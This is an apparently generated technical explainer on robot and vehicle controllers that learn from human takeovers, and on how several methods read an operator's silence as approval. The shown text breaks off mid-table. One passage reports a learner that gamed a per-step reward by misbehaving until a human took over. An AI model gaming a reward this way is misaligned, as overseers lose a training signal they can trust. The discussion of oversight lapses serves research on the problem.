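# When learning controllers read an operator's silence as approval

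## How does a controller learn from an operator's takeovers?

Some controllers for robots and vehicles keep learning while people supervise them. An operator watches the machine and takes control when something looks wrong, and engineers then retrain the controller on the record of what happened. A *takeover* is any act by which the operator takes control from the machine or stops it. A *silence* is a stretch in which the operator could have taken over but did not.

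Take a car that is learning to weave between parked cars on a two-lane, one-way road. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, gave this task to a real test car with simulated obstacles. In their layout the cars are 1.5 metres wide and the lanes 3 metres across, so a car in the middle of one lane clears a car parked in the middle of the other by 1.5 metres. Suppose that on one pass the learning car leaves only 1.2 metres. It hits nothing. The supervising driver does not touch the wheel, and the log of the pass goes into the next round of training. (The method of Kelly and colleagues discards such stretches; other systems keep them.)

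This pass illustrates most of the field's vocabulary. The *state* is the car's situation at a given instant, which here means its position on the road, its heading and speed, the distances to both edges of its lane, and the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead in each lane. An *action* is what the controller commands in response, here a steering angle and a speed. The *policy* is the learned rule that maps what the controller senses to an action, and training adjusts that rule. The controller may sense less than the full state. Kelly and colleagues write the state and the controller's input separately in their equations because a human driver has access to much that the policy's seven input numbers leave out. The *safety margin* is how far the controller's behaviour is from causing harm, measured in distance, time or some other way, and it shrank by 30 centimetres on this pass.

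A *reward* is a number that scores a single step, for instance minus one for a collision and zero otherwise. On that scale the pass at 1.2 metres earns the same as a pass at 1.5. A *value function* also counts later consequences: it is a learned score of how good or costly an action is in a given state, given what is likely to follow. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, train one that estimates a robot's chance of finishing its task. In effect it computes

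Q(s, a) = E[γ^k],

where s is the state, a the action, k the number of steps until the robot reaches its goal under its current policy, and γ a discount slightly below one. A robot that never reaches the goal scores zero. Hoque and colleagues call 1 − Q the risk. A value function could tell the two passes apart where the reward does not, if the tighter one left the car badly placed for the next obstacle, some 30 metres on.

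### Why copying a demonstrator is not enough

Writing a reward that covers everything a good driver cares about is hard, so engineers often use *imitation learning*, which starts from demonstrations instead. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a computer records the states and the expert's actions while the expert performs the task, and a learning algorithm fits a policy that predicts the action from the state.

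Cloning a demonstrator's behavior can fail because a policy's actions determine which states it meets next. One poor steering command puts the car somewhere the demonstrator never went. The policy has no example to follow there, so its next command is likely to be worse, and the car drifts further from anything in the data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that if a cloned policy errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a task of T steps. Roughly, each step carries a chance ε of a first mistake, and that mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. At five steering updates a second, one minute of driving is 300 steps. With ε at one in a thousand, the bound is 90 mistakes, compared with 0.3 if errors did not compound. Ninety is a worst case,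 but on some problems the mistakes of a cloned policy do grow quadratically with T.

More demonstrations of the same kind do not help much. When Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, the cloned policy did not improve with extra laps, because the expert's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck right against one, where it had no example to follow. Similarly, on the road, a demonstrator who always leaves 1.5 metres would supply no data on what to do at half a metre.

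Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the states that the learner visits. The first policy is trained on ordinary demonstrations. That policy then drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for every state it reaches. The algorithm adds these labelled states to the earlier data, trains a new policy on the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. In the kart game, each round used one lap of about a thousand data points, and after 15 rounds the policy no longer fell off the track.

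The theoretical bound also improves, with the extra cost relative to the expert now growing roughly in proportion to the task's length T, as uTε, where ε measures error on the states the learners themselves reached. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes every decision after it. It stays small when an expert could correct the mistake within a few steps, which is a fair assumption for a car 30 centimetres out of position but not for one about to clip a bumper.

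### Letting the operator decide when to step in

DAgger is awkward to use with a human driver. In its simplest version, the machine drives and ignores the human's steering, so the human has to provide steering labels without feeling their effect. In another version, control switches randomly between human and machine from one instant to the next, which Kelly and colleagues expect a driver to perceive as lag in the controls. Both versions can make the labels worse, and both let a partly trained policy control a car.

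HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) lets a human expert decide when to take over. The policy drives until the expert sees that the car has entered an unsafe region. The expert then takes exclusive control by turning the wheel, steers back to safety, and presses a button to return control to the policy. The algorithm adds only the expert's actions during these recoveries to the training set, and after each round it trains a new policy on all the data collected so far.

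Kelly and colleagues formalise the expert as a switch, g(x), which equals 1 when the state x lies outside the set of states the expert judges safe and 0 when it lies inside. The car then follows

π(x) = g(x) π_H(x) + (1 − g(x)) π_N(o),

where π_H is the human's policy, π_N the learner's, and o the part of the state that the learner senses. The training data are the pairs of o and π_H(x) for which g(x) = 1. The equation has no term for attention. It sets g to 1 the moment the car leaves the safe set, as though the expert always noticed and always acted. Kelly and colleagues concede the point in a footnote, where they call the method unsuitable for domains in which the expert cannot quickly spot and react to danger.

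When the expert can do this, the results are encouraging. All the policies started from 10,000 labelled actions, and DAgger and HG-DAgger then each had five more rounds of about 2,000. Over the first 5,000 samples of driving on the test car, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while the behavioural cloning policy collided once and left the road six times. That is very little driving, and Kelly and colleagues treat the comparison as a reason for further tests.

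*Human-gated* learning requires someone to watch all the time. Hoque and colleagues consider this impractical when a few people supervise many robots, so they study *robot-gated* learning, in which the robot decides when to ask for help. Their robot hands over control when the state is unlike its training data or when the estimated risk of failure is too high. In their user study, ten people each looked after three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task, conditions that may be close to a fleet operator's working day. The more recent *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate a task's progress from camera images, and calls for a human when progress drops sharply or stalls. According to *BlenDAgger* (2026), methods that learn from takeovers typically use one kind of gate or the other. *BlenDAgger* itself has no gate and blends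 the human's corrections into the policy's actions.

A robot gate saves the operator's attention, but the robot may not ask for help when it should. In *Physical AI*, a survey of the field, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) warn that fewer human interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety. The type of gate also affects what an operator's silence can show. Under a robot gate, silence mainly shows that the robot's own test did not trigger, and the operator may have been busy elsewhere by design. Silence is much more tempting to learn from under a human gate, where it looks like the judgement of a person who was watching.

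### What the log holds

The core of a takeover log is small. For the pass at 1.2 metres it might look like this:

| Item | The pass at 1.2 metres |
|---|---|
| State at each time step | Road position, heading, speed, distances to lane edges and obstacles |
| Machine's action | Steering angle and speed |
| Human's action | None |
| Time of takeover | None |
| Where the operator was looking | Usually missing |
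| Why the operator did nothing | Missing |

Software differs in how much of the robot's autonomous operation it saves. LeRobot, an open-source toolkit for robot learning, marks every frame in which a human had control. According to Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)*, its takeover mode saves only the human corrections by default, but one setting adds the autonomous stretches. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* tells operators to step in when the robot is about to make an irreversible mistake, hesitates, or strays from the expected path. The mark is the same in all three cases, so it doesn't show why the operator took over.

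Gaze data is missing for a more ordinary reason, which is privacy. The driver-assistance software openpilot uploads driving data by default, and its developers train new models on it. The logs cover the road-facing cameras, satellite position, motion sensors and the car's internal data network. Video from the driver-facing camera is included only if the driver opts in, according to the *openpilot Documentation*. For everyone else, the developers can reconstruct in detail what the car did, but they have no video showing whether the driver was watching.

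The driver may have done nothing at 1.2 metres because the gap looked fine, because they were reading a message, or for some reason in between. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) had human experts supervise a simulated car in traffic. Several times the expert did not react in time. At other times the expert saw a mistake developing and may have waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues therefore add to the usual log a rating, from 1 to 4, of how late each takeover came. A 1 means that the car had made only a minor mistake, and a 4 means that it had already crashed or that the expert could no longer prevent the end of the run. The rating is a sensible addition, and people can supply it from memory afterwards, but Zhu and colleagues asked for it only after takeovers, so it doesn't cover near misses that the expert never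 noticed.

### When takeovers fall

The problem begins when the operator watches less closely, perhaps because the machine has been doing well; Zhu and colleagues expect experts to trust a policy more as it improves. The operator then takes over less often, although the machine drives no better than before, and the learner counts the drop in takeovers as improvement.

Invented figures illustrate the ambiguity. Suppose a fully attentive and informed driver would take over ten times in 100 kilometres, and the actual driver does so on nine of those occasions. The driver's *catch rate*, the probability of a takeover when one is warranted, is 0.9. If training halves the number of dangerous moments to five and the catch rate stays the same, the log will show an average of 4.5 takeovers per 100 kilometres. It will show the same average if training achieves nothing and the catch rate falls to 0.45.

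The harm in the second case depends on how the learner treats silence. HG-DAgger ignores it, so when the driver misses a moment to take over, the learner misses a correction and the car keeps passing at 1.2 metres. Other methods learn from silence. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) assumes that whatever the car did while the expert left it alone was "good enough", and trains on it accordingly. If the driver was inattentive, the tight pass becomes an example to follow.

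Still, engineers hope for a fall in takeovers, and they see one when learning works. In the final round of Kelly and colleagues' experiment, the expert supplied fewer labels than planned. The researchers thought this was because the policy now stayed out of unsafe regions unaided. They had grounds to think so, since in simulation they had run their successive policies through the same eight obstacle layouts and counted collisions and road departures, a measure that did not depend on whether the driver had been paying attention.

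## Where in the algorithm does silence become approval?

Expert Intervention Learning keeps the stretches when the operator is silent, which HG-DAgger discards, and uses a single inequality to treat them as approval. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues presented the method at a robotics conference in 2020, then published a longer journal version with the full mathematics and an extra experiment.

The method assumes that the supervising expert considers some region G of state-action pairs good enough. While the robot stays inside G, the expert leaves it alone, even when it picks actions the expert would not have picked. As soon as the robot leaves G, the expert takes over and brings it back. If people behave this way, the log shows where G lies, because every state-action pair the expert let pass was inside it.

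The learner keeps a score Q(s, a) for the cost of action a in state s, and its policy takes the cheapest action available. In ThriftyDAgger a high Q was good, whereas here a low one is. The score is also not a value function in the usual sense, since there is no reward for it to add up. Only the log shapes it:

| Part of the log | Constraint on the cost score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silent steps | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
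| Last steps before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Steps the expert drove | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)), summed over all a′ |

B is the threshold between good enough and bad. Spencer and colleagues set it to zero, since only a score's position relative to B matters. The right-hand column lists *hinge losses*, which are zero while the constraint holds and grow in proportion to any violation. Training minimises the sum of these three losses over all the data gathered so far. A factor λ can give the expert's own steps more or less weight, but it was 1 in the experiments.

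Suppose one step of the pass at 1.2 metres currently has a score of 0.4. If the driver did nothing, the loss is 0.4 and training pushes the score down towards zero. If the driver took the wheel a moment later, the second row applies. The score is already above B, so the loss is zero and the score stays high. The car did the same thing in both cases, but under the top row the driver's inaction counts as approval, whether the driver was content or looking at a phone.

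Silence is a limited kind of approval. Once the score has dropped to B, further silence has no effect on it. Silence can therefore mark gaps of 1.2 and 1.5 metres as acceptable, but it doesn't make the smaller one preferable. Any ranking between them has to come from elsewhere, such as the expert's choices during takeovers. But changing one score also changes others. In the experiments with a model car, the score Q was a weighted sum of five features of a candidate manoeuvre: whether it crossed a boundary, how sharply it curved, its distance to the nearest obstacle, its distance to the planned path, and a constant. The same weights apply everywhere, so lowering the score of one tight pass can lower the scores of tight passes all along the route.

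Spencer and colleagues prove that after N rounds of the method, at least one of the policies so far has an expected loss of no more than ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the average loss of the best single choice of weights in hindsight and γ_N is a regret term that shrinks to zero as N grows. A corollary covers supervisors who can only press an emergency stop, so the training signal consists entirely of stops and silence. But the expert's behaviour defines the loss. If a driver never reacts to tight passes on the left, all of them count as good enough in the log, and a policy that keeps making them can still satisfy the theorem.

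### The window before a takeover

Spencer and colleagues chose to label the last 15 steps before a takeover as "bad", which is about three metres of travel. Their car plans 15 steps ahead, so by the time it reaches a bad place, that place has been within its planning range for about 15 steps. This planning range mattered more than the expert's reaction time. With a skilled driver, they found no need to label the start of the expert's recovery as bad too, even though the car is still in trouble then. They report that performance falls gradually towards that of HG-DAgger when the window is poorly chosen.

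The algorithm treats everything before the window as silence. If the expert reacts later than the window allows, the algorithm labels the original mistake good enough and only its aftermath bad.

Reviewers of Spencer and colleagues' conference paper noticed these weak points, and the conference put their reviews online. One asked what would happen if the window mislabelled part of a run. Another thought that some assumptions "would probably fail when used with real humans", such as the assumption that the expert takes over the moment the robot leaves G. This reviewer also said that people cannot watch a robot constantly, especially where one or two seconds matter. In the journal version, Spencer and colleagues acknowledge that supervision still requires alertness.

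### The right turn

The main experiment used a one-tenth-scale car that chose at each moment among 64 short manoeuvres. It had to follow a rough path around a rectangular track, and such a path may have sharp turns or even run through obstacles. In the right turn, driving through the tip of the corner changed the features only modestly but caused a crash. Every learner began with the same very bad weights and one full example drive, and each round then added a run of 50 to 70 steps. The human expert was told to take over as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering.

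| | Expert steps needed | Total steps needed | Jerkiness | Mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| Expert Intervention Learning | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| Human | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

The middle columns show how many steps a learner needed before it consistently drove the turn without a collision. Jerkiness and distance describe the policies after 24 rounds.

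The last column shows that learners not trained on silence also drove closer to obstacles than the human did. The human stayed 0.675 metres away on average, HG-DAgger 0.437, Expert Intervention Learning, which treated silence as approval, 0.396, and plain cloning 0.341. Cloning had no silence to learn from because the expert drove every step of its data, and HG-DAgger trained on no silent steps. HG-DAgger still fell 0.238 metres short of the human, which is 85% of Expert Intervention Learning's shortfall of 0.279 metres. Something other than silence must have drawn these learners towards the obstacles. The planned path is a plausible cause, since distance to it was one of the five features. Cloning's figure also reflects its failure to learn to avoid collisions.

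The remaining difference of about four centimetres in mean distance between Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger may come from reading silence as approval. Some difference would be expected, because Expert Intervention Learning aims for a policy good enough to avoid takeovers, and such a policy need not keep the expert's own distance. However, the figures come from a single corner and include no measure of spread. Mean distance also doesn't show how close the car came at its closest point. Because the driver was trying hard to be consistent, the experiment provides little evidence about lapses of attention.

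Training on silence clearly helped with smoothness. HG-DAgger's policy weaved through the turn, with nearly twice the human's jerkiness. Spencer and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which were mostly abrupt recoveries. Expert Intervention Learning also trained on the calm stretches between recoveries and was 38% less jerky, but it needed 88 more expert steps before it stopped colliding. A conference reviewer had called the comparison a bit unfair because HG-DAgger used only half as many samples. The jerkiness figures in the journal version at least come from policies trained for the same number of rounds.

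Two further experiments varied the expert. In the first, a simulated expert had its own cost function and took over whenever the learner's action scored above a threshold. Spencer and colleagues varied this threshold from aggressive to passive and found that, after 200 time steps, learners performed best with a threshold in between. An aggressive expert supplied many steps but prevented the learner from making mistakes it could have learned from, while a very passive one gave it neither corrections nor demonstrations. Even the passive expert checked every action against the same threshold, though, so its silence always had the same, if lenient, meaning.

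The second experiment removed that consistency. The learner drove in a simple racing game, and the expert was a neural network that often gave very different scores to scenes that looked alike. It let some bad states pass and interrupted some good ones, which Spencer and colleagues compare to supervision by a novice. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but then stopped improving, even with more rounds of the same supervision. HG-DAgger's plateau shows that a method that ignores silence can still depend on when the expert intervenes.

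### What HG-DAgger loses by discarding silence

Discarding silence because it is doubtful evidence can also cause problems, and Spencer and colleagues illustrate one with a small counterexample. At a junction, the learner can go left or right. Left leads to a place where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out. HG-DAgger trains only on that demonstration, so its loss does not distinguish a policy that keeps turning left and copies the recovery perfectly from one that turns right and never needs rescuing. Both have a training loss of zero. Strictly, the missing information here is the "bad" label on the steps before the takeover, but HG-DAgger discards those steps along with the silence.

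Kelly and colleagues derive one number, a risk threshold, from the moments when the expert takes over. Their policy is a set of neural networks, and the spread of the networks' outputs measures the policy's uncertainty. The algorithm records this uncertainty at each takeover and sets the threshold to the average of the last quarter of the records. In simulation, a policy that started in states below the threshold collided 12 times less often than one that started above it. However, the threshold's accuracy depends on the expert's timing. In one test layout, raising the threshold by a fairly small factor caused dangerous parts of the road to be classified as safe.

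Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, describe a different cost. If a new policy trains without its predecessor's own steps, its behaviour can change substantially from one round to the next. It then makes new mistakes, away from the places where people have supplied corrections. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), therefore copies the silent steps as well. It minimises

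‖π(s_I) − a_I‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²,

where I marks a step from a takeover, R marks a step that the robot chose itself, and training draws equal numbers of each. Takeovers are much rarer in the log, so each of them counts for more.

This was tested in 2020 on a simulated robot arm that had to thread a rod through a ring. The initial policy, trained on 30 demonstrations, succeeded 58.0% of the time. After three rounds of takeovers by one operator, HG-DAgger reached 75.3% and IWR 87.3%. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, they reached 69.6% and 87.5%. The two methods had collected different data by then, so comparing them on the same data is more informative. On the threading data collected with HG-DAgger, training on takeovers alone gave 75.3%. Adding the silent steps without rebalancing gave 80.0%, and adding them in equal proportion gave 87.3%. On HG-DAgger's coffee-machine data,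 success rose from 69.6% to 85.6%. Results varied by several points between training runs, but ignoring the silent steps lowered success by 12 to 16 points on identical data.

Expert Intervention Learning only requires the action in a silent step to score acceptably, whereas IWR trains the policy to reproduce it. The car's policy would have to copy the pass at 1.2 metres as though a human had demonstrated it. Because the previous policy made that pass, copying it mostly keeps the new policy close to the old one, and Mandlekar and colleagues describe the silent steps as regularisation. This is useful when the old behaviour was sound, but when the driver has missed a bad pass, it helps preserve the narrow gap against whatever the demonstrations would teach. IWR also copies the steps that led up to each takeover, including the mistakes that prompted it.

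Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, fixed that last problem. Their system, Sirius, sorts the log into four classes and gives each step the weight

w = P*(c) / P(c),

where P(c) is the share of class c in the log and P*(c) the share it should have in training. Takeovers get a share of one half, demonstrations keep their true share, and the 15 steps before each takeover get zero. That window corresponds to two seconds, the average reaction time of their operator. Ordinary silent steps receive what is left. For an invented log the weights work out as follows:

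| Class | Share of the log | Weight under IWR | Weight under Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 10% | 5 | 5 |
| Demonstrations | 20% | 0.56 | 1 |
| Steps just before a takeover | 10% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Other silent steps | 60% | 0.56 | 0.5 |

Sirius improved success rates over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and by 27% on a real arm, which inserted gears and packed coffee pods. When Liu and colleagues treated the steps before a takeover like any other silent step, performance fell. Each task had only one operator, who had to watch the robot constantly. The real-arm results come from one training run per method.

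Another point in favour of a silent step in Sirius is that all the data come from successful runs, since the robot always completed the task with the operator's help. That is evidence about the task, but it gives little indication of how close the robot came to failing along the way.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues also compared rules for deleting old runs, because storage fills up. In two simulated tasks they kept 500 runs, out of more than 3,000 in one and more than 1,600 in the other. Deleting the runs with the fewest takeovers first did as well as keeping everything, or better, and training converged twice as fast. No other rule achieved this, including deleting the most interrupted runs first. IWR shows that a learner needs some silent steps to stay steady, but evidently it does not need most of them, and the runs in which nobody intervened were the safest to delete.

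### Takeovers as a reward

Copying the human works less well when the human is a poor driver. Someone who always brakes hard just before a collision would teach the car to brake hard, when it would do better to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to argue for learning from the timing of takeovers, regardless of what the human does afterwards. The reward is −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest total reward.

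Zero is the highest reward available, so no policy can do better than one that never provokes a takeover and receives zero at every step. In their theoretical analysis, Luo and colleagues add a constant to this reward, so that each step without a takeover earns 1 and each step with one earns 0, which makes the approval explicit.

RLIF needs no fixed window, because the value function carries the penalty back to earlier steps. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, a single takeover 15 steps ahead gives the present step a value of −0.86, and one 100 steps ahead gives −0.37. If the driver fails to take over when needed, there is no penalty, and every step leading up to that moment is valued too highly.

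The method depends on takeovers being more likely when the policy acts badly. Luo and colleagues simulated an expert who compares the robot's action with their own. If the robot's action is worse by more than a tolerance δ, the expert takes over with probability β, and otherwise with probability 1 − β. In most runs β was about 0.95. It serves as the catch rate, but it also sets how often the expert interrupts without good reason. Their proof requires only that β is above one half and the same everywhere, so it does not cover an operator who watches some places more closely than others. On the scale where an uninterrupted step earns 1, an acceptable step earns β on average and an unacceptable one earns 1 − β. At β = 0.6 that is 0.6 against 0.4, a weak signal that still favors acceptable steps.

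One simulated walking task shows how much depends on the judge. The person taking over, also simulated, could score only about 20 on a scale where a reference expert scores 100.

| Training method | Final score |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 12 |
| RLIF, takeovers at random moments | 19 |
| RLIF, timing by a poor judge | 34 |
| RLIF, timing by a middling judge | 67 |
| RLIF, timing by a good judge | 103 |

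The learner far surpassed the person correcting it when a good judge timed the interventions, but did about as well as that person when the timing was random, with results that varied widely between runs. RLIF also worked with a real operator in 2023. A robot arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding in all 20 test trials after six rounds and about 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. These were short tasks under close supervision, and RLIF gets worse as takeovers become less informative, according to *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026).

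Engineers still use the same signal in 2026, but now tend to combine it with a reward for finishing the task. *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. A silent step earns 0 in simulation and −0.05 on real robots, as a small penalty for taking time. Silence alone therefore no longer earns the best possible score, because a robot that stands still without prompting a takeover scores lower than one that finishes the task.

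Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the timing of an operator's interventions varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of robot failures five times each and marked when they would step in. More than half of the marks differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second, and 13% of the second operator's differed by more than 100 frames. The operators had no other task and knew each video well by the fifth viewing. To handle this variation, *GAINS* learns a distribution of possible returns for each action, where RLIF learns only an average, and chooses actions with a tolerable worst case. Its success rate was 22% higher than RLIF's.

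The window before a takeover has survived as well, in a softer form. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026), in *Res-HIL*, keep an imitation policy fixed and train a second policy that adds corrections to it. They subtract a penalty from the task reward for the last I steps before a takeover:

r̃_{t−i} = r_{t−i} − λρ^i, for i = 0, …, I − 1.

The penalty has size λ at the last step before a takeover and shrinks by a factor ρ for each step further back, because earlier steps are less certain to be at fault. It applies only to the first few takeovers of a run, so that the penalties in a run with many interruptions do not outweigh the task reward. All other silent steps receive only the task reward. With 20 demonstrations and ten minutes of further training, *Res-HIL* beat two strong alternatives on all five tasks, and removing the takeover penalty made training markedly less efficient.

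Adding success rewards to RLIF stops the learner from treating a failure as ideal when the operator doesn't intervene. But a car that squeezes past at 1.2 metres still receives the full reward if it reaches its destination.

### Silent steps that inherit a value

*Proxy Value Propagation* uses neither a threshold nor a reward. When a human takes over, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, label the human's action with a value of +1 and the action it replaced with −1. Here a high value is good again. Silent steps get no label. Instead, training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of

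Q(s, a) = γ max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all actions a′ available there. This is the usual update in reinforcement learning with the reward left out. A silent step thus inherits a slightly discounted value from whatever comes next.

Silent steps inherit value in a less obvious way than in RLIF. Suppose the next state is one where the human took over. The human's action there has a value of +1 and the −1 stays with the overridden action, so the maximum is +1, and the silent step that led into trouble inherits a value close to γ. If the equation held exactly, steps leading to a takeover would have fairly high values, and a long silence that never reached a labelled state would have a value of zero. A neural network will blur this pattern, because a low value for one action also lowers its estimates for similar actions. Even so, the formula gives silence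 less direct credit than one might expect from Peng and colleagues' description of undisturbed steps as "aligned with human preferences".

They avoided plain rewards because of an early trial in which they gave the learner +1 for every step under human control and the policy learned nothing useful. It could collect the reward by misbehaving until the human took over.

In a driving simulator, their method reached its destination in 86% of test runs after 40,000 training steps, compared with 47% for IWR and 5% for HG-DAgger. It also needed less than half as many human steps as either. Silent steps contributed a good deal to the success rate, which fell to 22% without the inheritance rule. In a second simulator, leaving out the robot's own steps reduced the success rate from 73% to 33%. The baselines and these ablations appear to be single runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The trained policy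 was also less safe than its success rate suggests, crashing 0.90 times per run compared with 0.39 for the human demonstrator. Peng and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people stay attentive throughout training. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) applies the approach to mobile robots, again with no reward and no pretraining.

### One silent step under each method

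The table below compares an ordinary silent step (middle column) with a step just before a takeover (right-hand column). When an operator fails to take over when needed, steps that belonged in the right-hand column move to the middle one. The learner loses the correction, and under most of these methods, steps that should have counted against the policy also become neutral or count in its favour.

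| Method | Ordinary silent step | Step just before a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Contributes nothing | Contributes no training example; the policy's doubt at the takeover helps set a risk threshold |
| Expert Intervention Learning | Pushes the action's cost down to the threshold B | Pushes the cost above B, for the last 15 steps |
| IWR | The policy copies the action, at reduced weight | The policy copies the action, at the same reduced weight |
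| Sirius | The policy copies the action, at reduced weight | Weight of zero, for the last 15 steps |
| RLIF | Reward of 0, the highest available | Reward of −1 for the last step, which discounting spreads backwards |
| *GAINS* | Reward of 0, or −0.05 on real robots; success earns +10 | Reward of −1 for the last step |
| *Res-HIL* | Task reward only | Task reward minus a penalty that fades with distance from the takeover |
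| Proxy Value Propagation | No label; inherits γ times the best value in the next state | No label; inherits a value in the same way, while the overridden action itself gets −1 |

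## What can be inferred when an operator does nothing?

Most of the methods above fix the meaning of a silent step in advance, usually as some degree of approval. The driver who did not intervene in the pass at 1.2 metres may have approved of it, but may also have been looking at a phone, or looking at the road without noticing that the gap was 30 centimetres narrower than usual. A driver who did notice may have found a takeover too much effort, expected the car to move out again by itself, or reached for the wheel only after passing the parked car.

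Approval is the only one of these six explanations that supports the learner's conclusion. The next closest is that the driver expects the car to recover. That driver has judged the situation and may be right, but is accepting the outcome they predict, not the gap itself.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, note that treating a missing correction as an endorsement assumes that people can tell when a correction is needed. In their study, 60 people supervised a robot arm and tended to withhold necessary corrections when the robot was incompetent. The researchers had expected more missed corrections with a competent robot, so even the direction of such effects is hard to guess.

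To take over, an operator has to look, notice, decide to act, and act in time. The catch rate is the product of the probabilities of these steps, each conditional on the earlier ones. With invented values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, the catch rate is 0.52, so an operator who is fairly reliable at every step still misses nearly half of the moments that call for a takeover.

### How much one silence is worth

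Call a behaviour acceptable if a fully attentive and informed operator would leave it alone. Let c be the catch rate, and let f be the probability of an unnecessary takeover when the behaviour is acceptable. Silence then has probability 1 − f after acceptable behaviour and 1 − c after unacceptable behaviour. By Bayes' rule,

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − f) / (1 − c),

where the odds are the probability that the behaviour was acceptable divided by the probability that it was not.

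Suppose the learner is initially 90% confident that a pass at 1.2 metres is acceptable, which is odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that the operator takes over on 1% of acceptable passes (f = 0.01). If the operator catches 90% of unacceptable passes (c = 0.90), silence multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.10, or 9.9. If the operator catches 30%, silence multiplies them by 0.99/0.70, or about 1.4. A takeover multiplies the odds by f/c.

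| Catch rate | Confidence before | After a silence | After a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 90% | 98.9% | 9.1% |
| 0.30 | 90% | 92.7% | 23.1% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The 92.7% figure is only slightly higher than the 90% chance that the pass was good before the driver did nothing. The effect of silence is easier to see in the chance that the pass was bad. An attentive driver's silence cuts that chance from 10% to 1.1%, but an inattentive driver's cuts it only to 7.3%. In the bottom row, the driver is as likely to take over from a good pass as from a bad one, so silence is no evidence at all.

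Takeovers remain much stronger evidence than silence. Even the driver with a catch rate of 0.30 is 30 times as likely to interrupt an unacceptable pass as an acceptable one, so a takeover still reverses the learner's estimate of whether the pass was acceptable. This gives some support to methods that learn from takeovers and discount the silence around them.

### Ten silences from the same driver

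One silence from an inattentive driver is weak evidence, but many silences can add up to strong evidence if the driver's attention on each pass is independent of the others. Under that assumption, ten passes at 1.2 metres without a takeover would multiply the odds by 1.4 ten times, and confidence would reach 99.7%. The calculation treats the driver as deciding separately at every parked car whether to look up.

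Suppose instead that attention lasts. On one drive in three the driver watches throughout, catches 90% of unacceptable passes and interrupts 3% of acceptable ones. On the other two drives the driver reads messages and never takes over. The average rates are the same as before, c = 0.30 and f = 0.01, so a single silence again raises confidence to 92.7%. But if the gap is unacceptable, the probability of ten silences on one drive is

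1/3 × 0.1¹⁰ + 2/3 × 1 ≈ 0.67,

because a driver who is reading messages stays silent whatever happens. If the gap is acceptable, the probability is 1/3 × 0.97¹⁰ + 2/3, or about 0.91. The ratio is 1.37, and confidence after ten silences is 92.5%, marginally lower than after one. It would not rise above 93% however long the drive went on, since the additional silences mostly bear on whether anyone is watching.

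Learning algorithms often make the independence assumption for convenience. One example is policy shaping, a method in which people label a program's actions as good or bad. If each label is correct with probability C, and an action has received Δ more good labels than bad ones, the method sets the probability that the action is good to

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

At C = 0.7, one good label gives a probability of 70% and ten give 99.98%. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues use this formula with C = 0.7 in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015). They concede in a footnote that it is an approximation, since someone who has misjudged an action once may well misjudge it again.

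### Trainers who leave actions without comment

The rates c and f describe an operator's habits, which differ from one operator to another. The best evidence on this comes from people who train a program with praise and punishment, because they too leave many actions without a response. In an experiment reported in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014), participants trained a cartoon dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran up, down, left or right. The participant could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. Some participants came from a university and others from online forums for dog trainers.

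Across two such studies, the researchers sorted 227 training sessions by how often the trainer responded to right and wrong moves:

| Habit | After a right move | After a wrong move | Sessions |
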